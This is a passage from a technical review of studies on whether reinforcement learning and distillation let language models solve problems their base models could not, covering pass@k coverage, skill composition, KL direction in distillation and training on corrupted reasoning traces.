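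When given many attempts per problem, the model before reinforcement learning caught up with the trained model on problems with one function and narrowed the gap on those with two. On problems with three or more, the trained model stayed well ahead. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies found only sharpening because they used tasks the base model could already do well given enough attempts.

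This may explain the result on MATH500, where the base model reached 96% with 256 attempts and had little left to gain. It doesn't explain Yue and colleagues' result on their 821 competition problems, where the base model still failed on about 31% after 256 attempts and training didn't meaningfully reduce that share. A more likely explanation is that they trained on ordinary problems, which weren't designed to make the model combine skills it had already mastered.

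Other studies have found similar generalization on less artificial tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins maths problems so that each depends on the answer to the one before. On chains of three, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69% after training on pairs, compared with 40% after training on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78% and 58%. These scores are averages over single attempts, so the gains may reflect better reliability and not wider coverage.

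*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examines the structure of Countdown solutions. Each solution is a tree of smaller calculations, and the trained models could build trees with shapes not seen in training. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, some of which remained difficult for them. The order in which a model learns solutions therefore depends on how the calculations fit together as well as how many there are.

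Models trained with reinforcement learning also appear to combine skills poorly. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two separate maths skills often scored above 69% on each but almost always failed on problems that needed both. On problems that required a different solution strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the mixed results. It compares models trained on single operations, such as inserting an item into a list, with models trained on sequences of operations. Training on single operations transferred poorly to sequences, while training on sequences usually helped with both. The difference was greatest when a task split into branches that the model later had to merge. All the models could do the individual operations almost perfectly,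 but those trained only on single operations soon fell to near-zero accuracy on the full task as problems got longer.

This is consistent with the findings of Yuan et al., whose models also failed to combine functions until training included combined problems. He et al. also fine-tuned a model on worked solutions generated by a program. It did well on problems of the length it had trained on but much worse on longer ones, where reinforcement learning held up better.

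The main remaining disagreement is whether a model needs to see examples that combine skills before reinforcement learning begins. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on an unfamiliar form of arithmetic in which symbols stood for numbers. When fine-tuning had included two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model had learned the separate skills.

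One possible reason for the difference is the number of parts in the simplest combined problems. Yuan and colleagues' reinforcement learning included problems with only two functions, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues' combined problems had at least three parts. A model with no experience of combined problems may have solved these too rarely to get a useful reward.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning would discover a missing method. In their experiment, it improved and selected methods but didn't invent one. Some problems in their arithmetic required finding the result of a calculation, while others gave the result and required finding the starting number. The first kind is easiest to solve by working forwards, and the second by working backwards. A model that had only learned to work forwards scored 10.7% on the second kind before reinforcement learning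 and 11.0% after it. A model that had seen both methods learned when to use each, and its overall score rose from 47.0% to 95.7%.

### When does a shortcut count as a new ability?

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) come closer to showing a model learning a new method. They pretrained a small model from scratch on puzzles in which fixed rules replace one string of letters with another. Because they knew every rule and all the pretraining data, they could check each step the model took.

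In the reinforcement-learning task, the model had to reduce a long string to a single letter. If the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". During reinforcement learning, it started going straight from "bae" to "a". It also learned to make two unrelated replacements in one step. Nobody had shown the model these shortcuts, since pretraining had contained only single replacements and the reward depended only on the layout of the output and the final letter.

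The shortcuts let the trained model solve problems that the pretrained model could not. Even with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the pretrained model solved only one of 16 at the third of five difficulty levels and none at the two highest. The trained model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

This is good evidence that the model learned a new procedure, but weaker evidence that the problems had been too hard for the pretrained model. Abdulsalam and colleagues limited each solution to 256 tokens and defined the harder problems as those whose ordinary solutions didn't fit. The pretrained model may have known how to solve some of them but run out of tokens. Reinforcement learning taught it to do the same work in fewer steps, which is a real gain but a narrower one than learning to solve a new kind of problem.

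The experiment may also explain Kim and colleagues' result with the base model's own answers. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the model's successful attempts. Fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off, and the model took many invalid shortcuts. A successful attempt can contain a bad step that happens to do no harm, and fine-tuning trains the model to copy that step too. Reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts, so it discourages steps that are more common in failures than in successes.

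A similar result appeared in a larger model, Qwen3-4B. On a task that involved simplifying logical circuits, reinforcement learning enabled it to find short solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before training. Some of its new shortcuts also worked with different variables and on a type of problem it had never had to solve in training.

### Longer training and harder problems

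In the puzzle experiment, the model first got better at single replacements. Multi-step shortcuts became more common than single replacements only after about 12,500 rounds of training, so a shorter run would have looked more like sharpening. Training steps in a toy model don't translate directly to a large one, but studies such as Yue and colleagues' may have stopped too early.

ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning by Liu and others, makes this argument for language models. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues, it presents evidence that longer training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model failed even with extensive sampling. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods emerge in their own runs of 500 to 1,000 steps. They say that how training might go beyond existing methods is perhaps the most important question their work leaves open.

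Yue and colleagues' run suggests the opposite, because coverage kept shrinking up to step 450. But the run repeatedly used the same 2,000 problems, so it is weak evidence about long training on a large and varied collection. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training could eventually take a model beyond what its base can do.

Much larger training efforts have produced the AI proofs of 2026, such as OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse*. These proofs show that trained models can find solutions that were in no pretraining text. Outside researchers can't tell whether reinforcement learning created that ability, because they can't sample the laboratories' base models to see how often those models would have produced the same ideas.

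Another approach is to choose training problems based on what the model can currently solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem. They picked 10 problems that it could solve only after many attempts and 10 that were just out of reach, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to these. They then applied reinforcement learning to problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this process three times.

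The table shows pass@256 for the five models they trained, in percent, averaged over AIME24, AIME25 and MATH500:

| Starting model | Before training | After ordinary RLVR | After the curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

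The curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, there were 538 cases in which the starting model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these, but they no longer solved about 38 problems they had solved before.

Ordinary RLVR changes coverage only slightly on average, but its effect varies widely between models. Coverage fell by 15 points for Llama and rose by 14 for Qwen3-8B, so even ordinary RLVR doesn't always reduce it.

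However, the starting scores seem low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved no AIME24 problems with one attempt and 23% with 256, while Zhang and colleagues measured 20% with one attempt for the Qwen3-8B base model. If Cai and colleagues' tests cut off long answers, for example, some of the apparent gain in coverage may come from the models learning to finish within the length limit.

The curriculum also tests more than reinforcement learning, because a teacher wrote about 60 solutions for each model over the three rounds. Cai and colleagues compare the full method with the starting model and with ordinary RLVR, but these comparisons can't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from the effect of the choice of problems. The solutions may have supplied the first successes on problems where the model had none, and reinforcement learning could then have made those successes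 more reliable. If so, distillation would account for at least part of the wider coverage.

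## Does distillation widen the set of problems a student can solve?

Distillation sometimes widens the set of problems a student can solve. The clearest gains come from students trained on 800,000 traces. On-policy distillation has given mixed results, which seem to depend on how many problems the teacher can solve that the student can't. The results also depend on the number of attempts, because a large lead at around 50 attempts can almost disappear by 1,000.

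### A student that stays ahead of its base model

Yue and colleagues compared the Qwen2.5-Math-7B base model with three models derived from it: its instruction-tuned version, a version trained with RLVR, and a student that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces. RLVR-trained models usually fell behind their base models as the number of attempts grew. The distilled student stayed well ahead of its base model at every number of attempts. They conclude that distillation brings in new reasoning patterns from the teacher.

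Better formatting probably doesn't explain the lead, because RLVR also trains a model to format its answers properly, yet it didn't widen coverage in their tests. But the comparison covers only one student, trained on an unusually large number of traces from a much larger model. It shows that distillation can widen coverage, but not which of these factors was responsible.

### Does only new knowledge widen coverage?

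Kim and colleagues tried to find which ingredient of distillation matters by training a student meant to learn the teacher's way of working but no new mathematics. They gave the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math 256 attempts at each of the 7,500 MATH training problems. They kept only the problems it solved at least once, reasoning that solutions to these would contain nothing the model didn't know. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, then wrote eight solutions to each remaining problem, and the team fine-tuned the small model on up to four correct solutions per problem.

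This "reasoning-only" student improved from 60% to 68% on MATH500, but its coverage didn't grow. On both MATH500 and AIME25, its pass@k curve started above the base model's but fell below it as k increased. The curves also converged for a 3-billion-parameter model.

DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, which started from the same base model and trained on 800,000 traces, did solve more problems than that base model. With 256 attempts at each AIME25 problem, the student solved 21 (70.0%) and the base model solved 17 (56.7%). The base model still solved only 17 with 512 attempts.

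The two students also differed on problems the base model could barely solve. Of the 18 MATH500 problems that the base model had solved one to four times in 256 attempts, the reasoning-only student never solved seven and DeepSeek's student never solved two. As with RLVR, some of these losses are due to chance.

Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation widens coverage only when it introduces new knowledge. The experiment shows that a student can become more accurate by imitating a much stronger teacher without solving a wider range of problems. The teacher solved 76.7% of AIME25 in 64 attempts, so it was strong enough to have helped with harder problems. But the experiment doesn't show that new knowledge made DeepSeek's student different.

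The students differed in too many other ways. The reasoning-only student learned from QwQ-32B and trained on at most about 29,000 traces, while DeepSeek's learned from R1 and trained on 800,000. All of the reasoning-only student's training problems came from MATH, and the base model solved them in 64% of its attempts, which means few of the traces can have shown how to solve a very hard problem. More traces, harder problems or a better teacher might each have widened coverage.

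The filter also removed only about 210 of the 7,500 training problems, because the base model had solved the other 97.2% at least once. Training a student on the full set would have used nearly the same traces, and the student's coverage might not have grown either.

The filter also doesn't guarantee that the traces contained nothing new. The base model may have solved a problem once by trying cases, while QwQ-32B solved it with a theorem the base model didn't know. By contrast, Kim and colleagues infer from the number of DeepSeek's traces that they contained new knowledge, without checking their content.

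A simpler explanation is that the reasoning-only student didn't learn the teacher's way of working very well. It scored 68% on MATH500, while the same base model reached 74.8% through RLVR. Small models often need many traces before they benefit much, as He, Shafique and colleagues found with programming problems. With 800,000 traces on the same easy problems, the student might have learned to reason well enough to solve some harder ones.

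### When the student writes its own solutions

One might expect on-policy distillation to behave more like RLVR, because the student trains on its own attempts and the teacher only scores them. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tests this with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3 models with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters as students.

One group of students answered directly. The other two reasoned at length first, in what Qwen calls thinking mode. They had learned the format through fine-tuning, either on 5,878 short solutions from another source or on 1,524 of the teacher's own. With three student sizes and three maths tests, the three groups gave 27 comparisons.

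In all 27 cases, the distilled student's pass@1 was lower than the share of problems the same student had solved at least once in 48 attempts (32 on GSM8K) before distillation. For the 4-billion-parameter student that began with short solutions, one attempt after distillation solved about as many problems as four attempts before it. For the two smaller students in that group, one attempt after distillation solved about as many as two before it.

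These results suggest that distillation mainly made the student more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. But they don't show whether it widened the set of problems the student can solve, because they compare one attempt after training with many attempts before it. A student's single-attempt score can stay below its earlier many-attempt score even if it now solves problems it had never solved.

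Distillation widened the set of AIME 2026 problems that the 4-billion-parameter student could solve. In 48 attempts, it solved 12 of the 30 problems before distillation and 21 afterwards, raising its coverage from 0.400 to 0.700. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 13 to 47 percentage points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The student of the same size that had started with the teacher's solutions went from 12 to 22.

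It is less clear that the students had been unable to solve these problems. Failing 48 times in a row only rules out a success rate above about 6%. The first student had also just trained on solutions of at most 2,048 tokens, which may have taught it to end its attempts early. The second had seen longer solutions, but at first it gave an answer in only 37% of its attempts across the three tests, so some of its gain may come from learning to write the answer down.

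The smaller students that began with short solutions got worse on AIME 2026. The 1.7-billion-parameter student dropped from seven problems solved to six, and the 0.6-billion-parameter student from five to two. Those that began with the teacher's solutions improved, from three to seven and from one to two respectively, but they gave more than 100 answers per attempt on average, and an attempt counted as correct if any of its answers was right.

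In the two students that lost coverage, the share of attempts cut off at the length limit also rose, from 39% to 54% for the larger student and from 39% to 63% for the smaller.

Some attempts ran on without finishing because the teacher rarely indicated where to stop. When a student ended its reasoning, the teacher usually predicted stopping there too, but in a typical unfinished attempt, the probability it gave to stopping never rose above about one in ten million. The researchers searched the unfinished attempts for the correct answer, counting only answers that had at least three digits and didn't appear in the question. They found it in 30% of the larger student's unfinished attempts and 24% of the smaller one's, compared with about 4% expected by chance. Some of the apparent loss of coverage therefore comes from students failing to settle on an answer.

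Students that answered directly still ended their responses normally. Among them, the 1.7-billion-parameter student went from solving four AIME 2026 problems to solving nine, even though its teacher, which also answered directly, was much weaker than the thinking version.

### A search for newly solved problems

In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that a student could solve only after distillation, and found none. They gave the student 256 attempts at each of the 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, both before and after distillation. Where only the distilled student had succeeded, they drew 768 more attempts from the original student and read the solutions themselves. In every case, either the original student had a valid solution or the distilled student's reasoning was invalid.

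The original student solved 73 problems in total. After distillation, it solved 65 with one teacher and 63 with another, but the drop is hard to interpret because only the original student got extra attempts. Distillation clearly made the solvable problems easier, raising the success rate on 91% of them with the first teacher and 84% with the second.

This student probably had little coverage to gain. It was DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, and other developers had made both teachers by applying reinforcement learning to that same model. If that training had mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, the teachers would solve roughly the same set of problems as the student.

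*Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports this for one of the two teachers, JustRL. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, JustRL solved 85.8% across four maths tests, while the student already solved 87.5%.

Cui and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a teacher that wasn't derived from it, Qwen3-4B. In that run, 99.4% of the student's responses reached the length limit and 38% fell into severe repetition. They looked for newly solved problems only in the two successful runs, so their search doesn't show what a more capable teacher could add.

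### How far ahead does the teacher need to be?

Ge and colleagues tested eight student-teacher pairs on mathematics, programming and factual questions. The table shows each model's average coverage, the percentage of problems it solved at least once. The maths and factual tests allowed 1,024 attempts per problem, and the programming tests allowed 128 or 512. The rows run from the teacher's smallest lead in coverage to its largest.

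| Subject | Student | Teacher | Student before | Student after | Teacher's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | DeepSeek's 1.5B student | JustRL, 1.5B | 87.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| Maths | DeepSeek's 1.5B student | Skywork, 7B | 87.5 | 83.5 | 93.3 |
| Maths | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base after RLVR | 73.3 | 65.4 | 83.3 |
| Maths | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B after RLVR in maths | 79.2 | 83.5 | 91.9 |
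| Programming | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 52.3 | 59.5 | 67.5 |
| Facts | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B trained for factual accuracy | 29.1 | 38.0 | 46.8 |
| Facts | Qwen3-1.7B | SESA, an 8B search model | 29.1 | 37.6 | 48.6 |
| Programming | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B after RLVR in programming | 52.3 | 70.1 | 75.2 |

Coverage fell in the three pairs where the teacher's lead was 10 points or less and rose in the five where it was about 13 or more. This fits the idea that a student's coverage grows when the teacher can solve many problems the student can't. But eight pairs are too few to establish a threshold, and the pattern could also be due to the choice of student or subject, since all five gains came from Qwen3-1.7B and all three losses were in maths.

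The largest loss was on AIME24, where distillation raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's pass@1 from 4.2% to 12.0% but reduced the number of problems it solved in 1,024 attempts from 21 to 16. In maths, pass@1 rose but coverage fell in 10 of the 16 combinations of teacher and test with the first set of training problems, and in 12 of the 16 in a repeat of the experiments with a second set. This did not happen on any of the programming or factual tests with either set.

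The gains on factual questions may partly come from more varied guessing. One student's pass@1 on HotpotQA, a test of questions that require combining facts, fell from 5.6% to 5.2% while its coverage rose from 25% to 32%. Ge and colleagues also found that responses became more varied in the factual and programming runs. If a question asks for a name, a student that tries more names will hit the right one more often without knowing the answer any better. Another reason for doubt is that the students in Tang and Yang's controlled experiment mostly failed to learn new facts through on-policy distillation.

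Programming gives better evidence because lucky guesses are much rarer there. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, the original student's coverage had almost levelled off, rising only from 73.4% with 256 attempts to 73.8% with 512. After distillation from the 4-billion-parameter teacher, coverage reached 92.1%. On another set, MBPP+, the distilled student reached 80.2%, above this teacher's 77.5%.

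Even so, some of the gain may come from distillation restoring variety to the student's answers. Qwen3-1.7B had already been through post-training, which may have made it write nearly the same program on every attempt at a problem. Its base model might have solved some of the "new" problems given enough attempts.

### Why a better teacher can narrow coverage

It may seem odd that learning from a teacher with wider coverage can leave a student with less. Ge and colleagues explain this by looking at how much each problem contributes to pass@k. If training changes the chance of solving a problem from $p$ by a small amount $\Delta p$, then

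$$\Delta\,\text{pass@}k \approx k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\Delta p$$

With one attempt, a given change in $p$ counts the same on every problem. With 1,024 attempts, a small change has practically no effect on a problem the student solves 30% of the time, because the student is certain to solve it anyway. On a problem it solves once in 1,000 attempts, the same change counts about 370 times as much as it does with one attempt. Large gains on easy problems can therefore raise pass@1 while tiny losses on hard ones reduce pass@1,024.

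Ge and colleagues also show that such losses can occur when the teacher is better at every problem. In their example, a question has three possible answers:

| Answer | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Popular wrong answer | 89.9% | 99.7% |
| Other wrong answer | 10.0% | 0.1% |

The teacher is twice as likely as the student to give the correct answer, but they differ mainly in the probabilities they give the wrong answers. Training therefore first moves probability from the less popular wrong answer to the more popular one. Because the student almost never writes the correct answer, training does very little to raise its probability directly. As the popular wrong answer grows more likely, the correct answer's share shrinks slightly, to 0.097% after one training step.

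The example pairs this question with an easier one, on which the student improves from 30% to 30.6%. The average pass@1 rises from 15.1% to 15.3%, but the average pass@1,024 falls from 82.1% to 81.4%. If the student went on to match the teacher exactly, it would do better on both questions with any number of attempts. Pass@1,024 falls because training stops before the student reaches that point, as real training normally does.

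This mechanism applies to on-policy distillation, where the teacher can score only what the student writes. In trace distillation, the student can train on a correct solution that it would never have written, which is a good reason to expect trace distillation to widen coverage more.

### Why the studies disagree

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) seems to contradict the less favourable results for on-policy distillation. It reports that distillation raised both pass@1 and pass@64 in Alibaba's smaller models and took a tenth of the GPU hours of the four-stage training used for the largest models.

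The method was different, however. The small models first trained on responses written by the teachers, then wrote their own responses for a teacher to score. Some of the improvement in pass@64 may therefore come from trace distillation. The teachers in the second phase had 32 or 235 billion parameters, while most of the students had 14 billion or fewer, so the gap in ability between teacher and student was probably much larger than in Cui and colleagues' experiments.

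Sixty-four attempts may also be too few to show whether coverage grew. In one experiment by Ge and colleagues, distillation raised Qwen3-1.7B's pass@64 on AIME 2026 from 36.5% to 62.8%. With 1,024 attempts, the score rose only from 70.0% to 73.3%, a difference of one problem. Before distillation, the student could already solve most of these problems, but often not within 64 attempts.

The same may be true of the 4-billion-parameter student in *Solving Without Stopping*, which gained 30 points on the same exam with only 48 attempts. Some of that gain could remain with more attempts, since its teacher solved 27 of the 30 problems in 48 attempts. But the result alone is better evidence of a large improvement on rarely solved problems than of wider coverage.

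DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student kept its lead on AIME25 while the base model's coverage stayed flat between 256 and 512 attempts, so a small number of attempts doesn't fully explain the lead. The student was trained on 800,000 traces from a far stronger model, so the method, the number of traces and the gap between teacher and student all favoured wider coverage.

A few well-chosen teacher solutions may widen coverage more than thousands of solutions to problems the student can already solve. Cai and colleagues' curriculum widened coverage with only about 60 teacher solutions per model, though part of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

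### A comparison that could settle it

A decisive test of the claim by Kim and colleagues would change one thing at a time. It would start with a base model whose pretraining data is public, such as Olmo 3, so that researchers could check how much reasoning by other models it had already seen. They would sample the base model heavily on a large pool of hard problems and train separate copies on equal amounts of text:

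- The first copy would train on the base model's own rare correct solutions.
- The second would train on a teacher's solutions to the same problems.
- The third would train on the same teacher's solutions to problems the base model had never solved.

If the second copy gained coverage and the first didn't, the teacher's solutions would have added something even where the base model could already reach the answer. If only the third copy gained, that would support Kim and colleagues, although the gain could also come from better habits learned on harder problems. To separate these explanations, researchers could check which theorems and techniques the base model could already use, then compare hard problems that needed only those with hard problems that needed new ones.

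The experiment would need several training set sizes, say 1,000, 30,000 and 800,000 traces, because a small model might need the largest set to show any effect. Training another copy of the student by on-policy distillation, with the same teacher and problems, would show whether it matters if the student or the teacher writes the solutions.

All the copies would then need the same test on new problems, with the same length limit and answers that are hard to guess. Ruling out a success rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 failed attempts, three times as many as in the largest of these studies. The researchers should also test the untrained base model twice, since by chance it will solve some problems in one test but not the other.

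## What passes from teacher to student: facts, skills or habits?

A teacher's solutions can contain facts the student never learned, show the student how to combine steps it already knows, or demonstrate habits such as checking an answer. Students seem to pick up skills and habits fairly easily, but whether they pick up facts depends on the type of distillation. This matters for Kim and colleagues' claim that only new knowledge widens coverage.

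### An experiment with made-up facts

Solving a maths problem usually takes both facts and the skill to combine them, so we can't tell from an ordinary test score which of the two a student gained. Tang and Yang separated them by inventing facts that no model could have seen in pretraining. They filled 25 tables with random digits. Each table has 100 entries, one for every pair of digits, like a multiplication table with no rule behind it. To combine two four-digit numbers, a model looks up one pair of digits at a time. In Table 3, for example, 1234 and 5678 combine to give 9025, and a model can work this out only if it has memorised the entries for 1 and 5, 2 and 6, 3 and 7, and 4 and 8.

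The skill in the experiment is following the order of operations. If $a \circ_1 b$ means combining $a$ and $b$ with table 1, the two kinds of problem look like this:

$$\text{chain: } ((a \circ_1 b) \circ_2 c) \circ_3 d \qquad\quad \text{tree: } (a \circ_1 b) \circ_3 (c \circ_2 d)$$

In a chain, each result goes straight into the next operation, while in a tree the model has to work out the two brackets separately and then go back for the earlier result. The main tests used seven operations on eight numbers, so chains and trees needed the same number of lookups.

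Tang and Yang fine-tuned four base models, with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, on 20 of the tables and on chains. The resulting students had learned the 20 tables and could follow chains, but they hadn't learned the other five tables and almost never solved a tree. Tang and Yang then made teachers from copies of each student. One copy learned the five missing tables, another learned to solve trees with the familiar tables, and a third learned both. An unchanged copy served as a control, because distillation from an identical teacher should change the student very little.

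After on-policy distillation from the teacher that could solve trees, the students solved 79.10% of trees with unfamiliar shapes, compared with 0.72% after distillation from the control teacher. The teacher that had learned the missing tables helped much less. Its students correctly answered 13.12% of single-operation questions about those tables, compared with 0.03% for the control, and allowing 32 attempts raised their score only to 15.74%. They solved only 0.54% of chains made up entirely of those operations.

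This contrast is probably real, but the scoring exaggerates it. An answer counts only if all four digits are right, so a student that gets each digit right 60% of the time would score about 13%. In one example, a student wrote 0135 instead of 8135, which is one wrong lookup out of four. The students may therefore have learned a good part of the missing tables.

It is also unclear whether solving trees was a new skill. The base models had almost certainly met bracketed sums in pretraining, and the fine-tuning on chains may have taught them to ignore the brackets. A student that hadn't learned trees did work through one from left to right, as if it were a chain. Distillation may therefore have restored an ability that the earlier fine-tuning had suppressed.

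### Forward and reverse KL

The difference between facts and skills seems to come largely from the loss. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it has two directions. If the teacher gives the next token $v$ a probability $T(v)$ and the student gives it $S(v)$, then

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_v T(v)\log\frac{T(v)}{S(v)} \qquad\quad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_v S(v)\log\frac{S(v)}{T(v)}$$

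Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so a token the teacher favours counts heavily even if the student would never write it. Reverse KL, the usual choice in on-policy distillation, weights each token by the student's probability.

Suppose the right digit is 8. The teacher gives it 99% and spreads the other 1% evenly over the nine wrong digits. The student gives it 0.1% and spreads the rest evenly. The table compares the two losses. The pull on the right digit is how fast the loss would fall if the student's raw score for that digit rose. Raw scores are the model's outputs before it converts them into probabilities.

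| | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 6.78 | 4.59 |
| Part of the total that comes from the right digit | 6.83 | −0.007 |
| Pull on the right digit | 0.989 | 0.011 |

Both totals are large, but the pull towards the missing fact is about 86 times weaker under reverse KL. Reverse KL doesn't help much by lowering the probabilities of the wrong digits either, because the teacher gives all nine the same low probability. The student is left with a high loss and only a weak gradient to reduce it. Tang and Yang saw something similar in training. The reverse KL fell towards zero with the tree-solving teacher, but levelled off well above zero with the teacher that knew the missing tables.

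Switching from reverse to forward KL restored much of the factual learning. On single-operation questions about the missing tables, it raised the score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student from 11% to 54%, and that of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma student from 33% to 94%. Whether the student or the teacher wrote the text made almost no difference. For trees, the direction mattered little (the Qwen3 student scored 77% with reverse KL and 76% with forward KL), but letting the student write the text helped in three of four comparisons. ToDi, a method that mixes the two directions token by token, did better than either on both tasks, scoring 64% on the missing tables and 86% on the trees.

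Something besides the weak pull may have contributed to the gap. The pull is weak only when the student gives the right token almost no probability, and there are only ten digits. If the student guessed evenly among them, the right digit would start at 10%, and the pull would be 0.61 under reverse KL and 0.89 under forward KL. Tang and Yang report that their students did spread probability over several digits. The weak pull better explains a missing name or theorem, where the student has thousands of tokens to choose from.

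### Can reasoning traces teach facts?

Trace distillation resembles the forward-KL case. Its next-token loss, averaged over everything the teacher might write, is

$$-\sum_v T(v)\log S(v) = \text{forward KL} - \sum_v T(v)\log T(v)$$

The last term depends only on the teacher, so lowering the loss means lowering the forward KL. On-policy distillation's failure to transfer facts therefore doesn't carry over to students such as s1 or DeepSeek's distilled models. The experiment also shows directly that this loss can teach facts, since the teachers learned the five missing tables almost perfectly through ordinary fine-tuning, which uses the same loss.

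But a student can only learn facts that appear in the traces, and it may need to see them many times. In the forward-KL runs, each missing table entry appeared roughly 450 times in the 20,000 training problems, and the student trained on the full set three times. The Qwen3 student still got only 54%, though the learning rate was low. In a set of a thousand traces, a particular theorem might appear once or twice. Real theorems are easier to learn than random digits because they connect to what the student has already learned, but a thousand traces still leave little room to teach much mathematics, far less than DeepSeek's 800,000.

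Tang and Yang also tested on-policy distillation on real questions, using reverse KL and a version of Qwen3-4B-Base that they had tuned to follow instructions. The factual test had 809 questions about facts made public in 2026, after the model's training data ended. The maths test had 201 competition problems that weren't used in the distillation.

| | 2026 facts | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 11.25% | 17.41% |
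| Teacher trained on the facts | 84.55% | 13.93% |
| Teacher trained on maths | 12.24% | 43.78% |
| Student after the facts teacher | 9.64% | 19.40% |
| Student after the maths teacher | 10.75% | 23.88% |

The student learned none of the facts, even though it practised on the same 809 questions it was tested on. This is strong evidence that the problem isn't limited to tables of random digits. The evidence that skills transfer is weaker here than in the artificial task. The student gained 13 problems in maths, which closed only a quarter of the gap to the teacher. It gained four even from the facts teacher, which was worse at maths than the student. No forward-KL run used these questions, so it is unknown how well that remedy works on real facts.

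### Does it matter whether the traces are right?

If a trace mainly demonstrates a way of working, mistakes in it should do little harm. The s1 results suggested this, since nearly half of the traces in that dataset were wrong. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* by deliberately damaging traces. They began with 4,618 correct solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Qwen reasoning model, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on versions damaged in different ways. The scores are averages over four maths tests.

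| Training traces | Score | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before this training) | 56.7% | |
| Correct | 66.3% | 100% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% | 67% |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% | 66% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% | 55% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% | none |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | none |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% | none |
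| All steps swapped for steps from other solutions | 44.5% | none |

Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. The student trained on shuffled steps learned to use checking words but not when to use them. It still wrote long solutions full of these words, but more than 92% of its responses began with one such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", when there was nothing yet to reconsider.

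The claim about content is too strong. Training on wrong answers lowered the score by only 3.2 points, but that is a third of the gain from training. The digit experiment also left more correct content in the traces than replacing 70% of the digits suggests. Because some random replacements match the original, the correct digit still appears about 37% of the time, while each wrong digit appears about 7% of the time. A student that learns these frequencies and favours the most likely digit will still usually write the right one. When all the digits were random, that signal was gone and the student's score collapsed.

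Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, found that training on wrong answers did even less harm. They had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 problems 16 times each, which gave 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect solutions. Students trained only on the incorrect ones kept 94.7% of the gain in maths. They also improved on the training problems themselves. Qwen3-4B-Base rose by 21.5 points on problems where it had seen only wrong answers, compared with 23.3 points after training on right ones. This suggests that it had not mainly memorised the content, because then it should have repeated the mistakes.

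Yu and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter base model only on problems that it already solved in at least seven of eight attempts. This training set had just 444 problems, with many solutions to each. The student gained about as much as one trained on the 3,000 randomly chosen problems, and a 14-billion-parameter student showed the same pattern. These students had more parameters than their teacher and could already solve the problems, so they are unlikely to have learned much new mathematics from it. But the scores are averages over single attempts, so these students, like the reasoning-only student of Kim and colleagues, may have become more accurate without solving a wider range of problems.

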